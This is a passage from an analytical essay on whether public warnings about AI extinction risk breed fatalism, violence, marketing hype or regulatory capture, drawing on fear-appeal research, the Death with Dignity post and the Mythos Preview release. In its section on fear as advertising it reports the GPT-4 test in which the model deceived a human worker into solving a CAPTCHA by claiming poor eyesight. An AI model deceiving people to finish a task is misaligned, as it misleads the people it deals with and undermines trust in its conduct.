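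According to the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, the person does nothing. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 US health officials urged about 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but most people assumed their own homes were fine.

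If the threat seems serious, the person then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who are confident of both try to control the danger, while those who aren't try to control their fear instead, by refusing to think about the subject, deciding that the warning is exaggerated, or getting angry at the people behind it. These reactions get in the way of taking precautions.

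Witte turned this into a score, perceived efficacy minus perceived threat. A positive score predicts action against the danger and a negative score predicts avoidance or denial. The following invented example uses her scale, on which people answer each question from 1 to 7. One message says that criminals can copy your daughter's voice from a short video and use it to phone you in tears, asking for money. A second message gives the same warning and tells you to hang up and call her usual number.

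| Two questions on each point | Warning alone | Warning with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to happen to you? | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| How bad would it be? | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 |
| Is there a response that works? | 2 + 2 | 6 + 6 |
| Could you carry it out? | 2 + 1 | 7 + 6 |
| Efficacy minus threat | 7 − 21 = **−14** | 25 − 21 = **+4** |

The threat is the same in both columns, so one sentence of advice accounts for the whole difference. Nobody can offer equivalent advice in a warning about extinction.

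The model also predicts that making a warning more frightening can drive supporters away. Suppose a volunteer for an AI safety campaign has an efficacy score of 15 and a threat score of 12. The difference is +3, so she keeps volunteering. If more alarming messages raise her threat score to 20 while her efficacy score stays the same, the difference falls to −5, and the model predicts that she'll give up. Witte calls the point at which threat overtakes efficacy the critical point.

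Witte thought that the hazards people find both dreadful and unfamiliar, such as nuclear accidents, combine high threat with low efficacy. Superintelligence shares most of these features, since it is new, potentially catastrophic and out of the individual's control. Witte cites a poll from around the time of the Chernobyl disaster, when European authorities were telling people that their own reactors were safe. Among people living near two French nuclear sites, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect them if one happened.

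Applying the model to AI has two problems. First, Witte's worked examples subtract raw totals, but in her studies she converted each total into a standing relative to the other participants before subtracting. With that method, roughly half of any audience gets a negative score, however hopeful the audience is as a whole. The score may therefore show who is more likely to give up, but not whether a public has given up. Second, Witte called her tests of the score preliminary.

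The other, more serious problem is that Witte counts angry protests by people who live beside a reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial. This makes sense for a disease, because shouting at a health official protects nobody from infection. But one person can do little about a reactor or an AI company except join with others, and a protest may be the most effective action available. Anyone who uses the model to criticise AI warnings needs to say whether they worry that people will do nothing or that people will get angry.

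### People who never become afraid

A warning can only cause despair in people who have taken it in. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that most people never do. They want public pressure for AI regulation and think extinction warnings are a poor way to create it, partly because such warnings came last of the six themes they tested. They describe three psychological barriers.

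People avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever disturbed it. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch people's attention and then provoke this defence.

People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about the bias. Suppose the length of the tasks an AI system can complete doubles every four months. After two years, or six doublings, the system can complete tasks 64 times as long. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same absolute increase every four months would predict tasks only 7 times as long. A scenario in which AI improves itself to superintelligence in a few years looks like science fiction to that person.

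The last barrier is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives. Films about killer robots make the subject familiar but hard to take seriously.

All this predicts inattention rather than despair. In Witte's terms, people who misjudge the growth or can't picture the harm see little threat, so a remedy would make no difference to them, just as an easy test made little difference to householders who didn't worry about radon. Only the avoidance of death resembles what she calls fear control, where giving people something useful to do should help. So the usual criticism of Hinton or Hubinger, that they frighten people without giving them anything to do, doesn't apply to much of the audience that Trippenbach and colleagues describe.

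Their account doesn't fully explain one of their own examples, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed public opinion even though it showed viewers the destruction of their own society. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so the danger wasn't remote from experience. This explains how the film overcame the lack of personal reference, but not why thoughts of death didn't put viewers off, which suggests that this barrier is weaker than they claim. Coxon's resignation thread, which spread widely ten months after the paper came out, also suggests that a warning about extinction can get attention, although views are a crude measure and many viewers probably scrolled on.

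### Death with Dignity

The clearest reports of despair come from people who work on AI safety every day and can't easily ignore the risks. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

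Yudkowsky meant this as nearly the opposite of advice to give up. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and every doubling of the odds earns one point of dignity. One point raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, but a 1% chance only to just under 2%. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed can therefore still see their work as progress, even if it barely changes the probability of survival. Yudkowsky told readers not to accept death calmly, gamble on desperate schemes or lie about how much hope there was. At the end, he had an imaginary questioner ask whether it was all an April Fool's joke, and he answered in a way that let readers believe whichever they preferred.

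Readers' reactions to the post varied widely. One commenter said the attitude amounted to giving up. Another said the post had brought them to tears, and a third said that learning how little the experts had to offer had finally convinced them to work on alignment. According to *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, many people in the community thought the post was bad.

The most useful criticism came from Ladish (2022), who agreed with the strategy but found the slogan depressing, because "dying with dignity" normally refers to terminally ill people who have stopped fighting. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes its alternative slogan from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player works out which cards could still save the game (the "outs") and plays so as to win if one of them turns up. In the comments, Ladish wrote that a leading alignment researcher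 had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing had hurt their motivation. This is a second-hand report about one person, but alignment was a small field in 2022, and discouraging many of its leading researchers would have harmed it.

These reactions fit one detail of Witte's model. When a warning includes no advice on what to do, people fall back on what they already believe about their own abilities. A programmer with time to spare may take "nobody has solved this" as an invitation to work on the problem, while someone with no technical training may conclude that they are doomed. Warnings without a remedy are therefore less risky to give to researchers than to the public, though the researcher whom Ladish mentions shows that experts can become fatalistic too.

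The argument about defeatism has continued on the same forums. One commenter compared humanity facing AI to Native Americans facing European settlers. A reply in 2026 objected that Native peoples had no say in whether the settlers came or what they intended, whereas people are building AI and can still change what they build. The reply has a good point, because AI companies depend on chips, electricity and government permission, and voters have some influence over all of these.

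### The feeling that AI is inevitable

Technological determinism is the idea that a technology arrives and society then has to adapt. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) argues that this idea hides the people who make the decisions and makes their choices look inevitable. The institute she leads at King's College London surveyed the British public about resistance to AI, and 70 per cent of respondents felt that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible for them. She proposes collective action, citing lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres and the tens of thousands of people who have written to their MPs about access to private data.

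Devlin mainly objects to the message, spread by people selling AI, that everyone must get on board or be left behind. Predictions of extinction are not her main subject, despite her title. Warnings about extinction are therefore only one source of the belief that AI is unstoppable, and the advertising would continue without them.

Devlin's 70% figure is weaker evidence of fatalism than it might seem, because it concerns whether people can keep AI out of their own lives, at work or on their phones. People can find this impossible and still expect a law to change it, as many do with air pollution. Devlin also says that powerlessness is increasing resentment of the technology companies, and describes people who feel powerless and protest anyway. The simple version of the fatalism argument, in which helpless people withdraw, does not account for these protesters.

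### Does apocalyptic talk encourage violence?

Some critics fear that warnings will drive a few people to violence. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and come to see extreme acts as justified, because the ordinary rules no longer seem to apply. She finds this pattern in the Islamic State and among white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. Her examples closer to AI are Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombing campaign against modern technology lasted nearly 20 years, and the Zizians, a cult-like group that has been linked to six deaths and whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity.

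Her most recent case is the attack on Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house and set fire to a gate. Within an hour, they say, he was at OpenAI's headquarters threatening to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), court filings describe writings in which he warned of "impending extinction", and officials say he threatened Altman and other AI executives. The campaign group PauseAI said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also warns about AI, both condemned the attack.

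He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly argued for peaceful measures, and the judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports.

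If the allegations are true, his writings show that he thought about AI in the terms that public warnings use. They don't show that he would have stayed at home without those warnings, since a person in crisis may fix on whatever frightening subject is in the news. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* noted that nobody had established what events or content moved him from online discussion to violence. Even if he was mentally ill, the warnings could still have contributed, because a message can be harmless to almost everyone and dangerous to a few. A message that pushed only one listener in 100 million towards violence would on average produce one attacker if it reached 100 million people, and no survey would detect the effect.

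A commenter on Ladish's post raised this worry in 2022, saying that it wouldn't take many people. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. Aum's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, so the example is not very reassuring.

The argument about violence is hard to reconcile with the argument about fatalism. Someone convinced that nothing can be done has little reason to travel from Texas to California with a firebomb. Kaczynski was not a fatalist, because he believed that destroying industrial technology would prevent a disaster. Witte does allow that some people lash out because they feel helpless, so both arguments could be right about different people. But they lead to different advice. Telling listeners what they can do should reduce despair, but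 a violent person may already have his own idea of what to do. With such a person, it probably helps more to say plainly that violence is wrong and would not work.

Abrams calls openness about the risks "absolutely necessary" and wants it based on facts instead of fear. But her examples of apocalyptic talk by industry leaders include Altman's remark to a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." It is hard to imagine a milder honest warning. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified and that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

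### What people who warn say in reply

People who give early warnings often argue that the public has a right to know, and that withholding a true warning because it may dishearten people treats them as unfit to hear it. Until the 1960s most American doctors kept cancer diagnoses from their patients, largely for fear of destroying their hope. By the end of the 1970s nearly all said they told patients the truth, and few doctors today would want to go back. Yudkowsky adds the practical point that if well-meaning people lie to keep everyone calm, nobody will have reason to believe them when they do find something hopeful.

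The right to hear bad news is a good reply to anyone who wants silence, but most critics want less than that. A doctor who tells a patient the truth still chooses the words and usually stays to discuss what happens next. "Death with Dignity" could still be a bad title even if people have a right to hear the bad news.

The other reply is that people who warn of a danger can ask for something listeners can do now, even when nobody has a remedy. MIRI itself moved in this direction. By early 2024 it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. It therefore made public communication and policy its top priority (MIRI, 2024). An agreement to halt development, like Coxon's temporary ban, is a plan and not a remedy. That may not matter for preventing despair, since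 Witte's model concerns what listeners believe they can achieve.

Listeners may still doubt that the plan would work. A hypothetical reader hears that AI may kill everyone and that nobody knows how to stop it. She gives this message a threat score of 24 and an efficacy score of 5, for a total of −19. The message then asks her to write to her representative in support of an international agreement to stop. Writing a letter is easy, so her two answers about whether she could do it rise to 7 and 6. She doubts that the agreement would happen or hold, so she answers 3 and 2 on whether it would work. Her efficacy score is now 18 and her total is −6. The request has closed most of the gap, and the rest comes entirely from her doubts about the agreement.

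Talk of an unstoppable race strengthens those doubts. A company head who warns of extinction and then says that competition makes stopping impossible heightens listeners' sense of threat while weakening their belief that anything can be done about it.

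## The case that AI companies' warnings are marketing and a distraction

When the head of an AI company warns that its product may kill everyone, people wonder whether the motive is commercial. Critics say that such warnings advertise the product's power, that they lead to rules only large companies can meet, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a warning could distract the public without making the company money, or increase sales without affecting any law.

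### Fear as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers claim, describes it as criticism that both relies on hype about a technology and adds to it. Vinsel complained mostly about academics and journalists, who he said take a company's boasts about its power at face value and present them as threats instead of promises. Other critics now say much the same of the companies themselves, which can boast and warn in the same statement.

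Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives the example of the system card (a document on a model's training and failures) that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. The card described how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, by pretending to have poor eyesight. People such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari have repeated such accounts since. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. This is suspicious because leaving out the human help serves a company that wants to impress the public better than one that wants the public to understand a danger.

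Anthropic has used the danger of AI in a commercial. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July 2026 advertisement about asking the "hard questions" about AI.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the most careful case that the warnings are marketing. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market listings at around a trillion dollars. Investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and warning that AI could end civilisation makes it sound like one. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it.

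This version doesn't accuse anyone of lying, so proof of sincerity can't refute it. It is also milder than it first appears, because a warning can advertise a product and still be true. A neighbour who warns you that his dog bites may be advertising a good guard dog and telling the truth.

Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that fear sells AI. He studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found mostly themes of empowerment and efficiency. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks the warnings are terrible salesmanship. His *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026) imagines a door-to-door salesman whose microwave will leave your family unable to work and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. The range matches estimates by Altman and Amodei. Altman himself seems to agree that the warnings are bad for business. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman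 Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reports his complaint that the industry talks too much about extinction and lost jobs.

Investors may react differently from customers, though. The power to end the world is little reason to choose a chatbot, but an investor may take it as a sign of enormous profits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, believes that the warnings have made the leading companies richer. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), he says that venture capitalists invest billions more each time somebody predicts extinction, but he gives no figures to support this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction.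 The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence for Marcus's view, because the founders of both took the warnings seriously. This shows that warnings helped to create companies, but it doesn't show that companies issue warnings to raise money.

### The argument over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could then repair their systems before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon to developers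 less committed to using them safely.

On the podcast *Core Memory*, Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared it to building a bomb, threatening to drop it on people, and then offering selected customers a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear is a good way to justify it. But he conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that, in the same interview, he said some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release, though OpenAI would lean towards broad access.

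Anthropic promised its Project Glasswing partners free usage worth $100 million, so Altman's joke about the shelter was wrong to treat that sum as a price. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports another $4 million in donations to open-source security. Shared equally among about 50 organisations, the credits would come to roughly $2 million each. Altman still had a point, because credits cost a company less than their face value and can turn users into paying customers. Anthropic also set participants a price of $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes, so the restricted release was a product as well as a safety measure.

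When Altman spoke, outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute soon provided a partial check by testing models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. With so few runs, the difference is very weak evidence that Mythos is more capable. The results support Anthropic's claim that its model was dangerous, but weaken any impression that only Anthropic had such a model.

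On 7 May, a few weeks after Altman's remarks, OpenAI opened a limited preview of its own cybersecurity model. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) says access went to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's access system had several tiers and reached more people than Anthropic's, so Altman wasn't flatly contradicting himself. But OpenAI still restricted the model, either because it also thought general release was too dangerous or because it had noticed how well the marketing worked. The first explanation seems more likely, since people without Anthropic's interests were worried too. The independent developer Simon Willison had already been thinking that the industry faced a reckoning over security flaws, and that the problem might deserve a huge investment of time and money.

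### What a sincere warning would cost

Economists who study signals ask whether an act would make sense for someone who was only pretending. Suppose a precaution costs a company *C* and brings it commercial benefits worth *B*, such as publicity and new contracts. The company also values preventing the harm at *H*, which is zero if it doesn't believe its own warning. It takes the precaution if *B* + *H* is greater than *C*. If *B* alone is greater than *C*, a company that is pretending will take the precaution too, so outsiders learn nothing about a company's beliefs from seeing it do so.

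If holding back a model lost $300 million in sales but brought in $500 million through publicity and new contracts, any company would hold it back. If the lost sales came to $800 million, a company would hold the model back only if it valued preventing the harm it might do at more than $300 million.

By this test, a statement that AI might kill everyone is weak evidence because it is easy to make, though Smith would say it drives away many customers. The announcement of Mythos Preview isn't much stronger evidence, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what it lost in sales, and a company short of computing power might restrict an expensive model anyway. Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence, because lost sales mount up as news coverage fades, and OpenAI offered a comparable model within weeks. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, but the company's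 *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that access was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations when Mythos 5.1 came out.

A precaution taken without publicity is even more convincing. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and held it back partly out of concern about starting a race. It gave up the chance to be first and got almost no publicity at the time, although it has since benefited from telling the story. Pausing a model's training can also put a company at a disadvantage, because rivals keep working. A pause after an embarrassing accident is weaker evidence, unless it lasts longer than the company needs to make repairs or calm regulators.

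Employees who resign often lose money by doing so. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them. These sacrifices make it hard to see either man as part of a sales campaign, but they are not evidence of whether the companies they left are sincere.

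Josh Marshall's site Talking Points Memo noticed left-leaning critics dismissing Coxon's warning as an attempt to scare people. Its article *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* shares their distrust of the industry but calls this response too easy. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men with incomprehensible powers and now seems to believe it. If so, the warnings are sincere but unreliable. Gary Marcus accepts that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but doubts that people who build AI know much about war or how a machine could kill everyone.

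### Rules that suit the largest companies

The best-known version of the incumbency charge came from David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, who wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. Neither man was neutral, because Sacks was a venture capitalist and Meta gave its models away.

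Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), researchers with less at stake, made a similar argument on the day the extinction statement came out in May 2023. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they wrote that the industry leaders who signed it had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". They distrusted people who wanted both to profit from bringing fire and to be trusted as the firefighters.

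The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. If complying with a rule costs $2 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20%. The large company may be glad to pay if the rule drives the start-up out of business. Companies that want this would be likely to support rules that apply to small competitors and oppose rules that apply only to themselves.

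| Proposal | Whom it would restrict | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Opposed it | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers of the largest models, with the strictest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Did not endorse it, and asked that compliance with federal or European rules should count | Endorsed it |
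| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | State governments | Had already asked for relief from state laws | Opposed it |

OpenAI's record doesn't fit well with the charge that AI companies call for regulation to burden start-ups. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models, a rule that could keep competitors out. But OpenAI had already been lobbying European officials to avoid strict treatment of its general-purpose models, and the next year it opposed a bill aimed at the biggest developers. The company may be calling for regulation to look responsible while resisting specific rules, which deserves criticism but is a different charge.

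Anthropic supported rules that would bind Anthropic and exempt nearly every start-up, which is the reverse of what Sacks described. A more cynical reading is that it backed SB 53 because the law required little new of it and put more pressure on less careful rivals. The law mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic already published such plans. Thresholds that exempt most start-ups also don't protect every competitor. A company that releases a very large model for anyone to download can't control what people do with the copies, so liability for misuse would threaten it more than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The charge that incumbents use regulation to hold back competitors is strongest when made on behalf of these developers.

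Companies also cannot choose what a government does with their warnings, and if Anthropic's were meant to win favourable rules, they backfired badly. In June 2026 Anthropic was fighting export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI was nevertheless able to release a cybersecurity model that scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nobody explained why the two companies were treated differently. Anthropic temporarily lost the ability to offer Mythos 5 at all and later restored it for some US organisations with the government's approval.

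Marcus suggests how this can happen in an earlier essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, where he argues that predictions of imminent and enormously powerful AI convinced the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. When Amodei refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control, Pete Hegseth, who ran the department, turned to Altman instead. Anthropic and OpenAI have not become allies on regulation since. Altman said in October that a gap remained between them, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026).

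### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Lazar and colleagues were mainly worried about priorities. They asked whether the people who signed the extinction statement thought that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone. If so, they argued, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, as Lazar and colleagues believed most did, then inequality, concentrated power and the loss of freedom should come first. People can work on those harms now, without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. They also asked why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it won't deal with the AI it has.

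Part of this argument is weaker now, because many insiders, such as Hubinger with his 10%, expect the danger within a decade. But that expectation also makes it harder for the companies to answer the demand that they stop, and Amodei's call for a slower pace meets only part of that demand. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that would reduce present harms and be ready for new ones, without ignoring extreme risks. Someone worried about extinction could also support that.

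Marcus repeated the distraction charge on 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's thread. He defended Coxon against false claims about his career and agreed that AI poses many real risks. But he objected to the constant attention to human extinction, which he thinks has made those risks worse by enriching the companies that cause them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions each step by which extinction talk could distract from present harms. The talk would have to increase hype and investment, or the prominence of technology executives, and these would have to reduce work on present harms. The paper accepts that executives who promote self-regulation could have this effect, but notes that companies also worry publicly about present harms that might damage their brands.

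*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests a more basic part of the charge, that people who hear about extinction care less about everything else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines about AI, some presenting it as a catastrophic risk to humanity, some covering immediate effects on society such as bias, and some describing its benefits. Participants then said how much various AI risks worried them.

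The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. These results are evidence against the distraction charge, which implies that worry about catastrophe displaces worry about immediate harms.

The number of participants matters here because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If two groups of 900 people have the same underlying level of concern, their average answers will differ by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of individual answers) only one time in twenty. An experiment of that size would almost certainly detect a large drop in concern, but it could miss a very small one.

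The design does not test repeated exposure, and reading some headlines and answering questions soon afterwards is very different from following three years of news about superintelligence. Participants can also report great concern about both extinction and biased hiring software, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose which to feature.

### Newspaper space, legislative time and money

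*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but doesn't settle what happens to public agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

News coverage of AI can grow, so a story about extinction may displace a story about tax and bring readers to other stories about AI. But it may also displace the people who would have told those other stories. Prospect quotes the linguist Emily Bender complaining about how journalists covering Coxon's resignation decided who counts as an expert, and says they either ignored critical voices or put them in a "sceptics box".

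Warnings about extinction do not seem to have kept governments from addressing other harms from AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models, and it also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic harm, after signing 17 other bills on generative AI within 30 days.

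Dramatic fears can still lead lawmakers to focus on the wrong risks. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* describes early drafts of the European Union's AI Act that focused on AI manipulating the emotions of whole populations. Campaigners persuaded legislators to pay more attention to ordinary uses of software that supposedly reads emotions, such as in hiring. That fear wasn't about extinction, but the case shows that legislators can get distracted while writing a law and that determined advocates can correct this.

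At least some prominent organisations working on AI's present harms received more funding after the warnings of spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. This funding doesn't suggest that donors had lost interest, though the grants might have been larger without the talk of extinction.

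The clearest case of crowding out is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risks were about subjects connected with catastrophe, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to those problems.

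## Do frightening messages make people act or give up?

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe make people more worried about it, but worried people don't always act. The argument that warnings breed fatalism predicts that people who hear of a danger without a remedy will do less about it than people who hear nothing. Researchers have tested predictions like this for decades with health warnings, and more recently with messages about climate change and AI. The main weakness of the evidence is that most researchers asked people what they thought or intended, and only a few checked what people did afterwards.

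### Health warnings

In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. Those who received the frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on average on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This means that a random person from the frightening-message group would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

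Tannenbaum and colleagues tested a strong and a weak version of the fatalism argument. The strong version holds that a frightening message does harm unless it also assures people that the recommended action works or that they can carry it out. The weak version holds only that the message works less well without this assurance. The data supported only the weak version, since messages without the assurance had a smaller effect but not a harmful one.

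Results vary considerably between experiments. In one by Wong and Cappella, a more threatening anti-smoking message had no effect on intentions to quit (−0.01) when it gave smokers little encouragement, but a large effect (0.81) when it gave them a lot. In another, by Ordoñana and colleagues, the effect of a more threatening message was similar without encouragement (0.59) and with it (0.52), though only 92 people took part.

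Some messages failed badly. In 1966 Leventhal and Watts gave smokers and non-smokers a frightening message and recorded whether they went for a health check. The effect among 52 smokers was −1.57, so the message seems to have put many of them off, while it made almost no difference to 48 non-smokers. The smokers had the most to fear from a check, so this looks like the avoidance that critics of AI warnings describe. But a collection of 248 samples will contain some extreme results by chance, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

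They also checked whether a message can be too frightening by comparing the highest level of fear with a middle one in studies that had at least three levels. The most frightening messages did no worse than the moderate ones, but there was only partial support for the idea that they did better. A campaigner may therefore gain little by making a serious warning terrifying, but probably won't drive people away.

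Mentioning death didn't have the effects that terror management theory predicts. The messages in 89 of the samples used the word "death", and none of the three predictions that Tannenbaum and colleagues drew from the theory held up. This is some evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people dismiss extinction warnings because they can't bear to think about dying. It isn't conclusive, since reading that smoking may kill you is different from reading that AI may kill everyone.

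Researchers disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which Kok and colleagues argue that such messages work only in very rare cases. Among public bodies, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

Studies of frightening messages rarely measure what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination and their intentions to get vaccinated. Only one study, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got the vaccine. They showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in uptake.

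Health research also can't show how people react to a warning that recommends no action, because a fear appeal in these studies recommends one by definition. A message that leaves out the assurance still tells people to stop smoking or get a vaccine, and most of them already know that this would help. The meta-analysis therefore shows only that people can act without the assurance. When Hinton said in 2023 that he wasn't sure there was a solution, he gave his listeners no comparable advice.

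Health warnings are also mostly about the listener's own body. One experiment in the collection, by Powell in 1965, compared threats to the listener (an effect of −0.52), the listener's family (0.84) and the nation (0.01). Each figure is based on fewer than 30 people, so these results are weak evidence.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

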